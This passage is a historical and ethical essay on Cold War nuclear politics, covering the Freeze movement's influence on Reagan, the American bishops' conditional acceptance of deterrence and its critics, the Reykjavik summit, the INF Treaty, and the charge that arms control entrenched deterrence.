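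Heritage suspected the opposite, that the freeze led to abolition or worse. It argued that clergy who supported the freeze because they thought deterrence was immoral would, by their own logic, have to support unilateral disarmament. Heritage acknowledged that most supporters did not necessarily want total disarmament, though many of the leaders did. Forsberg was one of those leaders, but she wanted both superpowers to disarm together.

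### Did it change Reagan's policy?

Early in 1982 a State Department official told Forsberg and Kehler that protest movements were flashes in the pan. Within months the White House was taking the freeze seriously. *A Force to be Reckoned With*, by the historian Henry Maar, quotes an April memo in which national security adviser William Clark wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. Another aide warned that it would be very difficult to "totally neutralize" the movement and advised colleagues not to deride its supporters. A third thought the administration could co-opt part of the movement only by adopting "freeze language". In public, Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the movement. After the 1982 referendums, a delegation of supporters asked to meet him and, according to Kehler, received a form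 letter thanking them for supporting the President.

The memos show that officials feared the movement. They are mostly about how to present Reagan's policy, so they are better evidence that the Freeze changed his rhetoric than that it changed the policy itself. His rhetoric changed a great deal. In January 1984, at the start of an election year, he gave a speech about an imaginary Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, and what they would have in common with an American couple. A year later he called for "the total elimination" of nuclear weapons. Maar credits the movement with much of this change, while Paul Lettow credits Reagan's own long-standing wish to abolish the weapons. Reagan may have been voicing his convictions at a time when public pressure made his advisers want him to.

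Forsberg also believed that the movement drove Reagan to announce the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a shield against missiles, in March 1983. Maar found a letter from the previous July in which the physicist Edward Teller recommended such defences to Reagan, partly as a reply to the freeze. But Reagan had been interested in missile defence since at least 1979. The movement may have affected the timing of the announcement and made the plan more attractive to his advisers, without giving him the idea. The announcement certainly hurt the movement. In 1984 Kehler watched a film promoting the shield and, for most of it, thought the presenter had brought one of the Freeze's own films by mistake.

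The evidence that the Freeze led to arms talks is mixed. Negotiations on missiles in Europe opened in November 1981, before most Americans had heard of the Freeze, and owed more to protests in Europe. That autumn the administration also promised talks on strategic weapons, but it did not set a date until 31 May 1982, after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution and less than two weeks before the New York rally. This timing fits the findings of the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who studied American protest from Eisenhower to Reagan and concluded that it can push a president into negotiations, partly by strengthening members of Congress and officials who already want them. J. Michael Hogan, one of the sceptics, thought support for the Freeze was too shallow to have much effect. Forsberg overstated her case in saying that Reagan began negotiating in response to the movement around 1984. By then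 talks had already gone on for two years, and the Soviet side had walked out because American missiles had started to arrive in Europe.

The Freeze had the least effect on treaty terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished them on both sides, as Reagan had proposed in 1981. Many observers had dismissed his proposal as a way to avoid a deal. Forsberg thought the treaty was largely a response to the popular movements in America and Europe, but a freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and Washington with nothing similar to trade for them. The 1991 treaty on strategic weapons cut their numbers but still allowed new types, much as Forsberg had feared. Congress did limit the MX to 50 missiles, half of what Reagan had asked for, though it was also unhappy with his plans for where to put them.

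Forsberg's demand for a halt to nuclear tests came closer to success than her other demands. In August 1986 the House voted to stop all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet Union did the same. Edward Markey, who had introduced the freeze resolution in the House four years earlier, worked on the measure. The physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that Mikhail Gorbachev had already stopped Soviet tests on his own, and that American scientists had set up instruments in Kazakhstan to detect any new ones. They say this openness had a dramatic effect on the House. The Senate took another six years to agree, and President George H. W. Bush signed a testing moratorium into law in October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

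## Can deterrence be morally accepted on conditions?

In 1982 the Heritage Foundation claimed that clergy who thought deterrence immoral had to support unilateral disarmament to be consistent. The American Catholic bishops were already drafting a letter in which they tried to avoid this conclusion. Their church forbids the deliberate killing of civilians, even in retaliation, yet the threat to kill them may have prevented a war. "May a nation threaten what it may never do?" the bishops asked in *The Challenge of Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1983). They decided that the United States could keep its deterrent for now, provided it used the time to move toward disarmament.

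Joseph Bernardin, who led the drafting committee, told its members at the start that they would not support unilateral nuclear disarmament "under any circumstances", according to Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*. If the moral argument led to unilateral disarmament, they would therefore have to find a fault in the argument or decline to follow it.

### Discrimination and proportionality

Just-war teaching, which Catholics trace to Augustine, covers when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Two of its rules mattered most to the bishops. Discrimination forbids direct attacks on civilians, whatever the military gain. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a legitimate target, if it is likely to cause too much harm for the good it can achieve.

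American officials assured the bishops that they did not target Soviet civilians "as such". But the bishops had learned that the American war plan listed 60 military targets in Moscow alone. Nuclear strikes on all 60 would destroy the city even if nobody aimed at its people. The bishops judged that such attacks would be disproportionate, and thought it "perverted" to excuse the deaths of a million people because they happened to live near a military target.

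The officials also conceded that they were prepared to retaliate massively if necessary, and that the death toll would then be almost the same as if they had aimed at cities. The bishops held that a state may not even intend, as part of deterrence, a strike that breaks either rule. The American deterrent of 1983 failed that standard, though the bishops did not say so outright. They doubted that any use of nuclear weapons could be moral but did not rule out every use. In theory this left room for a deterrent that threatened only small strikes on isolated military targets, but they did not show that the United States had one.

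### What the bishops required

The letter set three conditions:

- The weapons may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. This excludes plans to fight a long nuclear war or to "prevail" in one.
- A state may have enough weapons to deter an attack, but it may not seek superiority.
- Each new weapon or change of doctrine must be judged by whether it makes disarmament more likely or less.

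The bishops applied these conditions much as an arms controller might have. They opposed missiles that could destroy the other side's silos but were easy to destroy themselves, a description that fitted the MX. They supported deep cuts and a full test ban, and urged NATO to move toward a pledge of no first use while it built up a conventional defence. But a new submarine that made deterrence more stable could still fail their third condition if it made disarmament less likely. Roscini later interpreted Article VI in a similar way, as permitting arms control only as part of a good-faith process toward disarmament.

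The conditions owed much to Pope John Paul II. In *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly* (1982), which Cardinal Agostino Casaroli read to a UN session on disarmament on 11 June, the Pope wrote that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable" in the conditions of the time, as a step toward disarmament and "certainly not as an end in itself". He warned that a search for balance easily becomes a search for superiority.

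In one respect the Pope was more lenient than the American bishops had been. In 1979 Cardinal John Krol, speaking for them in support of SALT II, had said the declared intent to use strategic nuclear weapons was wrong. He would tolerate possession only as the lesser of two evils, and only while negotiators worked toward ending deterrence. Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order* quotes his warning that if hope of this disappeared, the church would "almost certainly" have to condemn possession as well as use. The 1983 letter spoke of acceptance instead of toleration, and it did not state as plainly what would happen if its conditions were not met.

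The drafts also changed on new weapons. The second draft, released shortly before the November 1982 elections, called for a "halt" to testing, production and deployment, in language close to the Freeze campaign's. The third changed "halt" to "curb". Education Week (1983) reported that Bernardin called the new draft more "flexible" and that it reflected the views of some conservative clergy and the Reagan administration. A government building the MX could claim to be curbing the arms race, but not to have halted it. On 2 May 1983 the assembled bishops restored "halt" with almost no opposition (Cort, *The Bishops Stay the Course*). They adopted the letter the next day by 238 votes to 9 (Christianity Today, *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*).

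### Wohlstetter's objection

The bishops never found an acceptable set of targets. They rejected attacks on cities outright because such attacks break the rule of discrimination. They also distrusted plans to attack missiles, which would spare more civilians but threaten the enemy's ability to retaliate, making a crisis more dangerous. Schelling had noticed the same conflict between sparing civilians and keeping a crisis stable in 1960, and he preferred weapons that could only hit cities.

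Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, thought the bishops should have chosen military targets. In a *Commentary* essay in June 1983, he attacked their letter and the Western officials who relied on threats to Soviet cities. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, he complained that the West had spent twenty years threatening to annihilate civil society in the East, even though carrying out the threat would end it in the West too. He thought slogans such as "Use, Never" implied that a government should not answer even a limited nuclear attack that left it with much still to lose. An enemy who noticed this might not be deterred. Wohlstetter wanted weapons accurate enough to destroy military targets without killing many civilians.

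He was right that the bishops wanted the benefit of a threat while condemning nearly every way of carrying it out. But his remedy depended on keeping a nuclear war limited, which former officials had told the bishops was improbable. The bishops placed the burden of proof on anyone who claimed otherwise. Greater accuracy would also make silos easier to destroy, so his policy could make war more likely even if it reduced the harm a war would do.

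### Is it wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do?

Other Catholics thought the bishops had been too lenient. Their case against deterrence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is always wrong to kill innocent people intentionally.
2. If an act is wrong, it is also wrong to intend it, even if one would do it only in circumstances that may never arise.
3. Nuclear deterrence includes an intention to kill innocent people if the enemy attacks.
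4. So nuclear deterrence is wrong, even if it works and nobody ever fires a missile.

Anyone who wants to keep a nuclear deterrent has to reject one of the premises. Some abolitionists reject one too. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, believes there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence but that this isn't one of them.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the American philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) challenged the principle that it is wrong to intend a wrong act. He admitted that the principle seems obvious. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is nearly as bad as if he had killed him, even if the neighbour never insults him again. But the man doesn't form this intention to prevent the insult, whereas a government intends to retaliate so that it will never have to. The government may have no desire to kill anyone.

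Kavka imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would discover a bluff. The intention would very likely work. If it failed, however, retaliation would clearly be wrong. It would punish the leaders who had attacked and stop them from dominating the post-war world, but Kavka thought the deaths of many millions of innocent people were a conclusive reason against it. Kavka assumed that when a disaster of this size is at stake, a person should do whatever has the best expected result, as long as this carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He drew three paradoxes from the case:

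- It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.
- A rational and good person cannot form it, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate.
- It can therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt himself, so that he becomes someone who would retaliate.

He added that a government with the intention already might be wrong to reform itself. Kavka admitted that the last two paradoxes are hard to accept, and thought they showed a real conflict between how we judge acts and how we judge people. His argument also depends on how much the intention reduces the danger. Suppose the chance of war with a deterrent is 1%, and a war would kill 100 million people on each side. The expected toll is then 2 million. Without the deterrent there would be no retaliation, so an attack would kill 100 million, and the expected toll would exceed 2 million only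 if the chance of attack rose above 2%. Counting deaths alone, the intention is worth having only if giving it up would more than double the risk. Kavka stipulated that the intention was very effective, but nobody knows whether real deterrent intentions are.

Germain Grisez, an American Catholic moral philosopher, accepted all three premises. In *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent* (1982), he compared a government that practises deterrence to a terrorist who threatens to set off a bomb unless he gets what he wants. The terrorist hopes nobody will die, but he is already willing to kill. Grisez didn't think aiming at military targets would help, because civilian deaths are part of what makes the threat frightening, and a government that relies on those deaths to deter an enemy cannot call them an unwanted side effect. This argument is persuasive against the policy he quotes, under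 which retaliation would be "focused on Soviet values" (a technical term for people and property). It is less persuasive against a government that genuinely plans to spare civilians, since an enemy may fear civilian deaths that the government would try to avoid.

Grisez, Joseph Boyle and the legal philosopher John Finnis developed the argument in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). A review in The New York Review of Books describes their answer to the suggestion that leaders might be bluffing. A president could secretly resolve never to retaliate, but submarine crews must be ready to fire when ordered. The threat is credible because thousands of people sincerely intend to carry it out. This also makes Kavka's idea of self-corruption less far-fetched, because a president need not change his own character if he can train other people to obey.

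The French bishops took a more permissive view in a letter of 8 November 1983. France's small force was aimed mainly at Soviet cities, so the bishops could not rely on American-style assurances about military targets. They held that destroying a population would be sinful, but that France could threaten to do so to protect itself from Soviet domination, because threatening to use a weapon is different from using it. Kavka's first paradox gives this position some support. But the position does little to help a submarine officer decide what to do if he is ordered to carry out an act that his own bishops have told him would be a crime.

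Grisez also rejected the American compromise. He argued that Catholic tradition lets an authority tolerate other people's wrongdoing when it can't prevent it without causing other harm, but not its own wrongdoing, which it could simply stop. In his view, promising to disarm later does not make deterrence acceptable, since the intention to kill is just as wrong in the meantime. In response to the Pope's message, he noted that John Paul II had spoken about deterrence in general, not the American version, and allowed that the Pope might have been wrong.

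Under this argument, arms control is not an acceptable moral compromise, because a government with 200 well-protected warheads intends the same thing as one with 20,000. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez accepted that the West should give up its deterrent unilaterally and that the consequences might be terrible. They expected the Soviet Union to reduce Western countries to the position of Finland at best and Poland or Czechoslovakia at worst. Erich Fromm had relied on an optimistic view of Soviet behaviour to make unilateral disarmament attractive, but Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought it was a duty even if the Soviet Union behaved as badly as they expected.

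That makes their position consistent but hard to accept for anyone who doesn't share their belief in absolute prohibitions. The philosopher Michael Walzer, for instance, agreed that killing the innocent is wrong but thought a community facing destruction may have to do it. The theologian James Turner Johnson called their argument so compelling within its own framework that "it hardly matters that it is wrong" (Johnson, in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*).

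### What happens when the conditions fail?

The American bishops described their acceptance of deterrence as strictly conditional but set no deadline and named no event that would end it. Some of their colleagues warned that supporters of an arms build-up might use even a conditional acceptance to justify it, and pointed out that deterrence had not led to substantial disarmament. The letter acknowledged their concern but did not adopt their conclusion.

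The United Methodist bishops in the United States did adopt it in 1986, in *In Defense of Creation*. They argued that the continuing arms race had undermined whatever case there was for deterrence as a temporary measure, and that churches should no longer bless it. Yet they did not ask the United States to disarm alone, and they would allow the nuclear powers to keep some weapons for a strictly limited time while eliminating them together in agreed stages. Methodist and Catholic bishops could therefore support the same treaty while disagreeing about whether to call the existing policy acceptable.

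The Catholic bishops reviewed their position in 1988 and kept it. They could point to some progress, since the superpowers had just signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In a message that year, John Paul II said that security based on nuclear deterrence carried "a far too high risk level" (Vatican, 1988). In 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and the "current conditions" of 1982 no longer held, the American bishops said that eliminating nuclear weapons should be a goal of policy as well as a moral ideal.

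In 1998 a group of 75 American bishops, acting without the authority of the whole conference, concluded that the conditions were no longer being met. In their statement, which appears in CCNR's *75 U.S. Catholic Bishops*, they argued that deterrence was supposed to be an interim policy, but that Washington now planned to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely and the church could no longer accept this. They were applying the third condition to the government's stated plans, which is probably how the 1983 letter should have been used from the start. The conference did not follow them, which suggests that a condition has little force unless people agree in advance how to judge whether it has been met.

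Pope Francis went further in November 2017, two months after the Vatican joined the TPNW. He said that the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession" should be firmly condemned. He emphasised the risk of accidents and the fear on which the weapons depend, so his case rested less on the premises about intention than Grisez's did. At Hiroshima in November 2019 he called possession immoral. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church* calls John Paul II's 1982 message the peak of the church's conditional approval of deterrence.

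Leo XIV, who became pope in 2025, has continued in this direction. In his peace message for January 2026, he criticised nuclear deterrence as based on fear and domination by force rather than on law and trust. But the Vatican still asks the nuclear powers to disarm together, under verification. Grisez thought that calling their deterrent immoral required more of them than that. In February 2026, as New START was about to expire, Leo urged governments not to let it lapse without a successor, although the treaty allowed the United States and Russia to deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads each.

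## Why was abolition resisted after Reykjavik?

The American bishops had accepted deterrence on condition that their government used the time to work toward disarmament. At a summit in Reykjavik on 12 October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev briefly agreed to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years, but they left without signing anything because they could not agree on where the United States could test missile defences. Margaret Thatcher and much of the American defence establishment were less worried by the failure than by how close the two men had come to a deal.

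### Gorbachev's plan for the year 2000

Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 14 January 1986 with a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by the end of the century, and announced it publicly the next day. Over five to eight years the superpowers would halve their strategic weapons and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and every nuclear power would scrap its tactical weapons and stop testing. From 1995 they would all eliminate their remaining nuclear weapons. Gorbachev also wanted a ban on space weapons, which would have stopped Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

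The Soviet General Staff had drafted the plan without expecting Washington to accept it. In a Soviet general's account cited by the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016), the staff's chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, reasoned that if the Americans did agree, the Soviet Union could "make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons". Gorbachev thought Reagan might accept. His spokesman and biographer, Andrei Grachev, believes Gorbachev also "trapped" his generals, who could hardly oppose deep cuts after proposing to eliminate nuclear weapons.

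Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, thought the plan was propaganda meant to kill SDI. Reagan, according to his adviser Paul Nitze, first asked why they should wait until 2000. He sent envoys to the allies, most of whom disliked the idea. His reply to Gorbachev in February endorsed abolition as a goal, but his only new offer concerned intermediate-range missiles.

### From half to zero

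When Gorbachev proposed a quick meeting that September, American officials expected little from it. In their briefing book, they assumed that the best available result was a limit of between 5,500 and 6,400 ballistic missile warheads, according to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), a collection of the American and Soviet documents.

Gorbachev opened on 11 October with a much larger offer, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises. Both countries would cut their strategic arms by half and eliminate their longer-range intermediate missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union would limit those it kept in Asia. Both would keep to the 1972 ABM Treaty for ten years and confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory. Experts led by Nitze and Akhromeyev negotiated through the night and agreed on the 50% cut. The leaders came close to agreeing on the intermediate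 missiles the next morning, but Gorbachev refused to settle that issue separately from missile defence.

That afternoon the two sides exchanged texts that went well beyond the 50% cut.

| | American text | Soviet text |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic arms | Halve strategic arms |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles | Eliminate all strategic arms, including bombers |
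| Missile-defence tests until 1996 | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits | No tests of space-based parts outside laboratories |
| After 1996 | Either side may deploy defences | The two sides negotiate about what to do next |

The American text would have left both countries with bombers and cruise missiles. The Soviet Union had only a limited bomber force, which favoured the United States, but its air defences were much stronger than American ones, so American bombers would have had more trouble getting through. Gorbachev asked why the second stage covered only missiles when the first covered everything. Reagan said he had received a message during the break that the Soviets cared mainly about ballistic missiles, but Gorbachev said they did not.

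Reagan then asked whether they meant to get rid of cruise missiles, battlefield weapons and everything else. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), the American record of the session, he added that eliminating all nuclear weapons would be fine with him. "We can eliminate them," Gorbachev replied, and George Shultz, the secretary of state, said, "Let's do it." The two leaders would leave the drafting to their negotiators in Geneva, and Gorbachev would come to the United States to sign. Nobody mentioned the British, French and Chinese arsenals, the armies in Europe or how inspectors would check for hidden bombs during this exchange.

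### The word "laboratory"

Gorbachev then returned to missile defence. He insisted on confining research and testing to laboratories for ten years, while Reagan wanted to do whatever the ABM Treaty allowed. Their governments disagreed about what the treaty allowed. Reagan saw a shield as insurance against a future madman or a cheat, like keeping a gas mask after banning poison gas. He asked why anyone should object to a defence against missiles that would no longer exist.

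Gorbachev was worried about an American missile shield in the years before 1997, while arsenals were being cut. A shield that can stop 300 warheads is nearly useless against 6,000, but it could neutralise a force that a treaty had cut to 300. The American proposal prohibited deployment until the end of 1996, but Gorbachev feared that the United States would use the ten years until then to test a system in space and have it ready to deploy. Reagan had offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him.

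Both men also feared their critics at home. Reagan had promised never to give up SDI and said that conservatives were already "kicking his brains out". Gorbachev said that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test in space. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour and not to reject an agreement over one word. Gorbachev answered that it was a matter of principle, and they left without an agreement.

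The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), the Soviet record, matches the American one on all the main points. Some differences are trivial, such as whether Gorbachev tells Reagan he is three steps from becoming a great president (the American version) or two (the Soviet). The American record ends with Gorbachev sending his regards to Nancy Reagan, while the Soviet record ends with Reagan saying, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway."

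The Soviet and American records also differ, in a way that may matter more, on an offer Gorbachev made near the end. In the Soviet record, he offers to sign "in two minutes" if Reagan will ban tests in space, and does not mention laboratories. In the American record, he makes the same offer but then reads out his draft sentence again, including the word "laboratories". If the Soviet version is right, he may have been hinting at a compromise that Reagan missed. On 30 October the Politburo discussed such a compromise, which would have allowed tests in the air and at ground ranges but not in space. Reagan had refused to rule out tests in space, so Savranskaya and Blanton go too far when they write that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula.

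So the leaders agreed orally to abolish nuclear weapons, on a condition that was never met. The Reagan administration soon played this down. *NSDD 250*, the White House directive Reagan signed on 3 November, kept the elimination of ballistic missiles as an American goal, but Savranskaya and Blanton note that it left out what he and Shultz had said about all nuclear weapons. In December Reagan told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, that the Soviets had "brought up the idea of all nuclear weapons" at the end of the summit, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*. Gorbachev had proposed abolition in January, but both records of the summit's final session show that Reagan raised it there.

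### Soviet armies and American promises

James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, wrote soon after the summit that the quarrel over SDI had saved the West from its own "recklessness". In TIME's *The Dangers of a Nuclear Free World*, he argued that without nuclear weapons the country with the strongest army would dominate Europe and Asia. The Soviet bloc had an advantage of 5 to 2 in tanks and 3 to 1 in artillery. Thatcher had written to Reagan in February that Gorbachev's plan was dangerous and that a nuclear-free world would favour the East.

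Akhromeyev's reasoning supports them, though they could not have known about it. The public evidence was less clear. Tank counts did not reflect the tanks' quality or the doubtful loyalty of Polish and Czechoslovak troops. Some Western analysts, such as John Mearsheimer, thought NATO could stop a Soviet attack without nuclear weapons. In June 1986 the Soviet bloc had also proposed that each alliance withdraw 100,000 to 150,000 troops. But equal cuts make the ratio worse for the smaller army, so this offer gave Thatcher little reason to change her mind. Gorbachev did not announce large one-sided cuts until December 1988.

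The critics were also defending extended deterrence, the American promise to use nuclear weapons if necessary to protect an ally. General Paul Kelley, the head of the Marine Corps, told Reagan in December that this promise had "really depended on ballistic missiles". *The Reykjavik Summit and European Security* (Yost, 1987) reports that Washington's apparent indifference to West European security was what disturbed many West Europeans most. But Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, had told Reagan's envoy in February that he supported the goal of total elimination, although his country would have been the main battlefield in a conventional war.

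Extended deterrence was a decisive argument against abolishing all nuclear weapons in ten years, because the United States could not promise to defend its allies with weapons it no longer had. It was a weaker argument against the American text, which kept bombers and cruise missiles. Weinberger, who opposed the text, admitted that its effect on conventional deterrence was "ambiguous". Bombers and cruise missiles are slower than ballistic missiles, so Moscow might have feared an American response less. But if the United States no longer faced Soviet ballistic missiles and built the air defences it lacked, it would suffer less damage in a nuclear war, and its threat to use nuclear weapons first might become more believable.

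Schelling's test was whether a weapon tempts anyone to strike first, and eliminating ballistic missiles would have had mixed effects by that test. Bombers take hours to arrive, so a leader would have had more time to find out whether an alarm was false. But Schlesinger objected that the United States would also lose its submarine missiles, the part of its force that an enemy could not find, and would go back to relying on bombers at a small number of vulnerable bases. Submarines could have carried cruise missiles instead, but these have to get past air defences.

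Thatcher had a more particular concern because her government was buying Trident, an American ballistic missile. If the United States had given up ballistic missiles, it would have had little reason to go on making Trident. Reagan might therefore have ended the purchase before Labour, which was promising to cancel it, had the chance. When Thatcher met Reagan at Camp David in November, they agreed to give priority to halving strategic weapons and to a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and he reaffirmed that Britain would get Trident. Reagan later said he had told her that negotiations on chemical and conventional forces would have to begin before anyone eliminated ballistic missiles.

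### What it would cost, and who would cheat

In NSDD 250 Reagan asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to eliminate ballistic missiles by 1996 without increasing either the risk to the country or the defence budget. His new national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, in *Elimination of Ballistic Missiles*, passed on their answer, which was that they could hold the risk steady or the cost, but not both. Holding the risk steady would cost about $390 billion more than planned:

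- $139 billion for other nuclear forces, mainly bombers and the aircraft that refuel them
- $110 billion for defences against bombers, submarines and hidden missiles
- $140 billion for conventional forces, in case the Soviet Union expanded its own

The Chiefs' plan to abolish the fastest nuclear weapons involved buying many slower ones. They expected the Soviet Union to do the same, and to have about 450 bombers and up to 2,000 sea-launched cruise missiles by 1996. They did not estimate the cost of replacing all nuclear weapons.

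When the Chiefs presented the figures in February 1987, Shultz replied that the increase came to about $30 billion a year, which he would describe to the public as "the cost of getting out from under this terrible threat". The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* gives the defence budget under discussion as $312 billion, so the increase was roughly a tenth. The cost of conventional forces was the least certain part. White House staff, in a paper since published by the State Department, called the Chiefs' case for it "essentially an assertion at this point". Weinberger answered Shultz that Congress never raised defence spending for more than two or three years in a row, and Shultz admitted that the administration had lost its last two budget fights. The country could have afforded the plan, but Weinberger was probably right that Congress would not have paid for it.

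James Woolsey, a former arms control negotiator, thought the Soviet Union would be able to keep some missiles secretly while the United States would not. "I believe a proposal of that sort is entirely unsound, unwise and irresponsible," he told a congressional panel in December (the Los Angeles Times' *Eliminating Ballistic Missiles Dangerous, Scowcroft Contends* (1986)). This was the breakout problem again, and Moscow had just begun to deploy missiles on lorries, where they are easier to hide than in silos. Reagan saw SDI as insurance against cheating and had refused to give it up. But Weinberger, a champion of SDI, pointed out that the United States would need defences before 1996 to guard against cheating, and Reagan's own text did not allow it to deploy them until the last missile was supposed to have gone.

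### Had anyone thought it through?

Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, told the same panel that Reagan had "cast a doubt on the structure of deterrence", the basis of American policy for forty years. Richard Nixon later wrote that no summit since Yalta had threatened Western interests so much. Henry Kissinger had long distrusted negotiation by heads of government, and a critic in the New York Review of Books thought the improvised bargaining at Reykjavik proved him right.

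Shultz rejected the charge of poor preparation. In his memoir, excerpted as *What Really Happened at Reykjavik*, he maintained that the American team had consulted the allies and arrived with positions the whole government had cleared. The administration had also spent weeks that winter studying what a world without nuclear weapons would require. But this defence doesn't cover the last afternoon. Between two and three o'clock, Shultz handed over the ten-year timetable for eliminating ballistic missiles, and Reagan misunderstood which weapons the Soviets wanted to eliminate. Three weeks later, Reagan asked his military chiefs to work out the consequences.

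More staff work might have produced a better text, but it would not have satisfied the critics. Schlesinger and Scowcroft wanted to keep a nuclear deterrent, and nearly all of the critics preferred the 50% cut. Schlesinger thought abolition diverted effort from attainable goals like that one. He thought Reagan should have addressed Gorbachev's "legitimate concerns" about SDI tests in exchange for the cut.

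### The treaty that survived

Some evidence supports Schlesinger's complaint. The leaders had almost agreed on intermediate-range missiles on the Sunday morning, but Gorbachev made that agreement conditional on the larger bargain. On 28 February 1987 he agreed to negotiate on these missiles separately, and that summer he gave up the ones he had wanted to keep in Asia. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December.

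The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those without nuclear warheads. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each country stationed a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. The treaty did not cover warheads, so both governments could keep the nuclear explosives they had removed from the missiles. The talks on halving strategic weapons continued and led to the START treaty of 1991.

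Krepon (2021) argues that deep cuts "became possible only with the pairing" of two leaders who were abolitionists at heart and cared little for deterrence orthodoxy. The critics' response to the INF Treaty supports him. In April 1987 Nixon and Kissinger warned against withdrawing the missiles from Europe without conditions, because the Soviet advantage in conventional forces would remain. A president who shared their view of deterrence might have held out for terms Moscow would not accept. Gorbachev also had to overrule his General Staff, which wanted to keep some of the missiles.

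But arms control officials had already done much of the work. Reagan had first proposed eliminating this class of missile in 1981, and by February 1986 his staff had a detailed plan for doing it. Edward Rowny, an American negotiator, recalled discussing ideas with Soviet officials before the summit about how to count the weapons on bombers, which the Soviet side then proposed in Reykjavik. People who believed in deterrence also helped create the political pressure on Moscow, since NATO had put its own missiles in Europe and the Soviet Union could get them removed only by making a deal.

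Krepon is more persuasive about Gorbachev than about Reagan, because most of the final terms were American and Gorbachev was the one who changed position. His wish to eliminate nuclear weapons probably made it easier for him to give up more than twice as many missiles as the United States did, though he also had a weak economy and wanted to spend less on defence. The American proposal of 1981 became a treaty because Gorbachev accepted it. American officials had prepared it as a negotiating position and had not expected Moscow to agree, just as Akhromeyev's staff did not expect Washington to accept their proposal.

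The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of testing and deploying a missile that it banned.

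## Did arms control lead toward disarmament or entrench deterrence?

The INF Treaty and the START treaty of 1991 are the best evidence that patient bargaining leads to fewer nuclear weapons. But the superpowers had been bargaining over missiles since 1969, and their combined arsenal kept growing until 1986. Many abolitionists think the bargaining helped it grow. Their main argument against arms control, the legitimation charge, is that regulating a dangerous thing makes it seem acceptable to own and so prolongs its existence. The charge covers several mechanisms, and the record supports some of them much better than others.

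### How a treaty might entrench the weapons it limits

Alva Myrdal ran Swedish disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973 and came away disappointed from the Geneva disarmament talks. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she accused the superpowers of playing a cynical game against everyone else. According to Joseph Kruzel's review, she argued that they adopted half-measures that gave an illusion of progress while sustaining the arms race. Jonathan Schell, who had proposed weaponless deterrence in 1984, attacked arms control in *The Folly of Arms Control* (Foreign Affairs, 2000). In *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), the international relations scholars Craig and Ruzicka extended the attack to the NPT and the organisations that defend it.

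These critics and others describe at least five ways in which arms control might keep nuclear weapons in place:

- A treaty that limits some weapons seems to approve the rest, and governments put their effort into whatever it leaves open.
- A government builds a weapon so that it has something to trade, then decides to keep it.
- Military chiefs and legislators demand new weapons in return for supporting a treaty.
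- Experts debate which forces make deterrence most stable, so anyone who questions deterrence itself sounds like an amateur.
- The NPT lets five states own weapons that it forbids to all its other members, and a temporary exception hardens into a right.

### What SALT I left open

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles, SALT I. The agreement froze launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, at 1,710 for the United States and about 2,350 for the Soviet Union, but it did not limit warheads.

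By 1975 the United States had replaced 550 older missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads. SALT I counted these as 550 missiles, but they carried 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union's larger missile allowance was therefore less of an advantage than it looked. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, an aide to Henry Kissinger, explained this to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Haig said American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union, according to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016).

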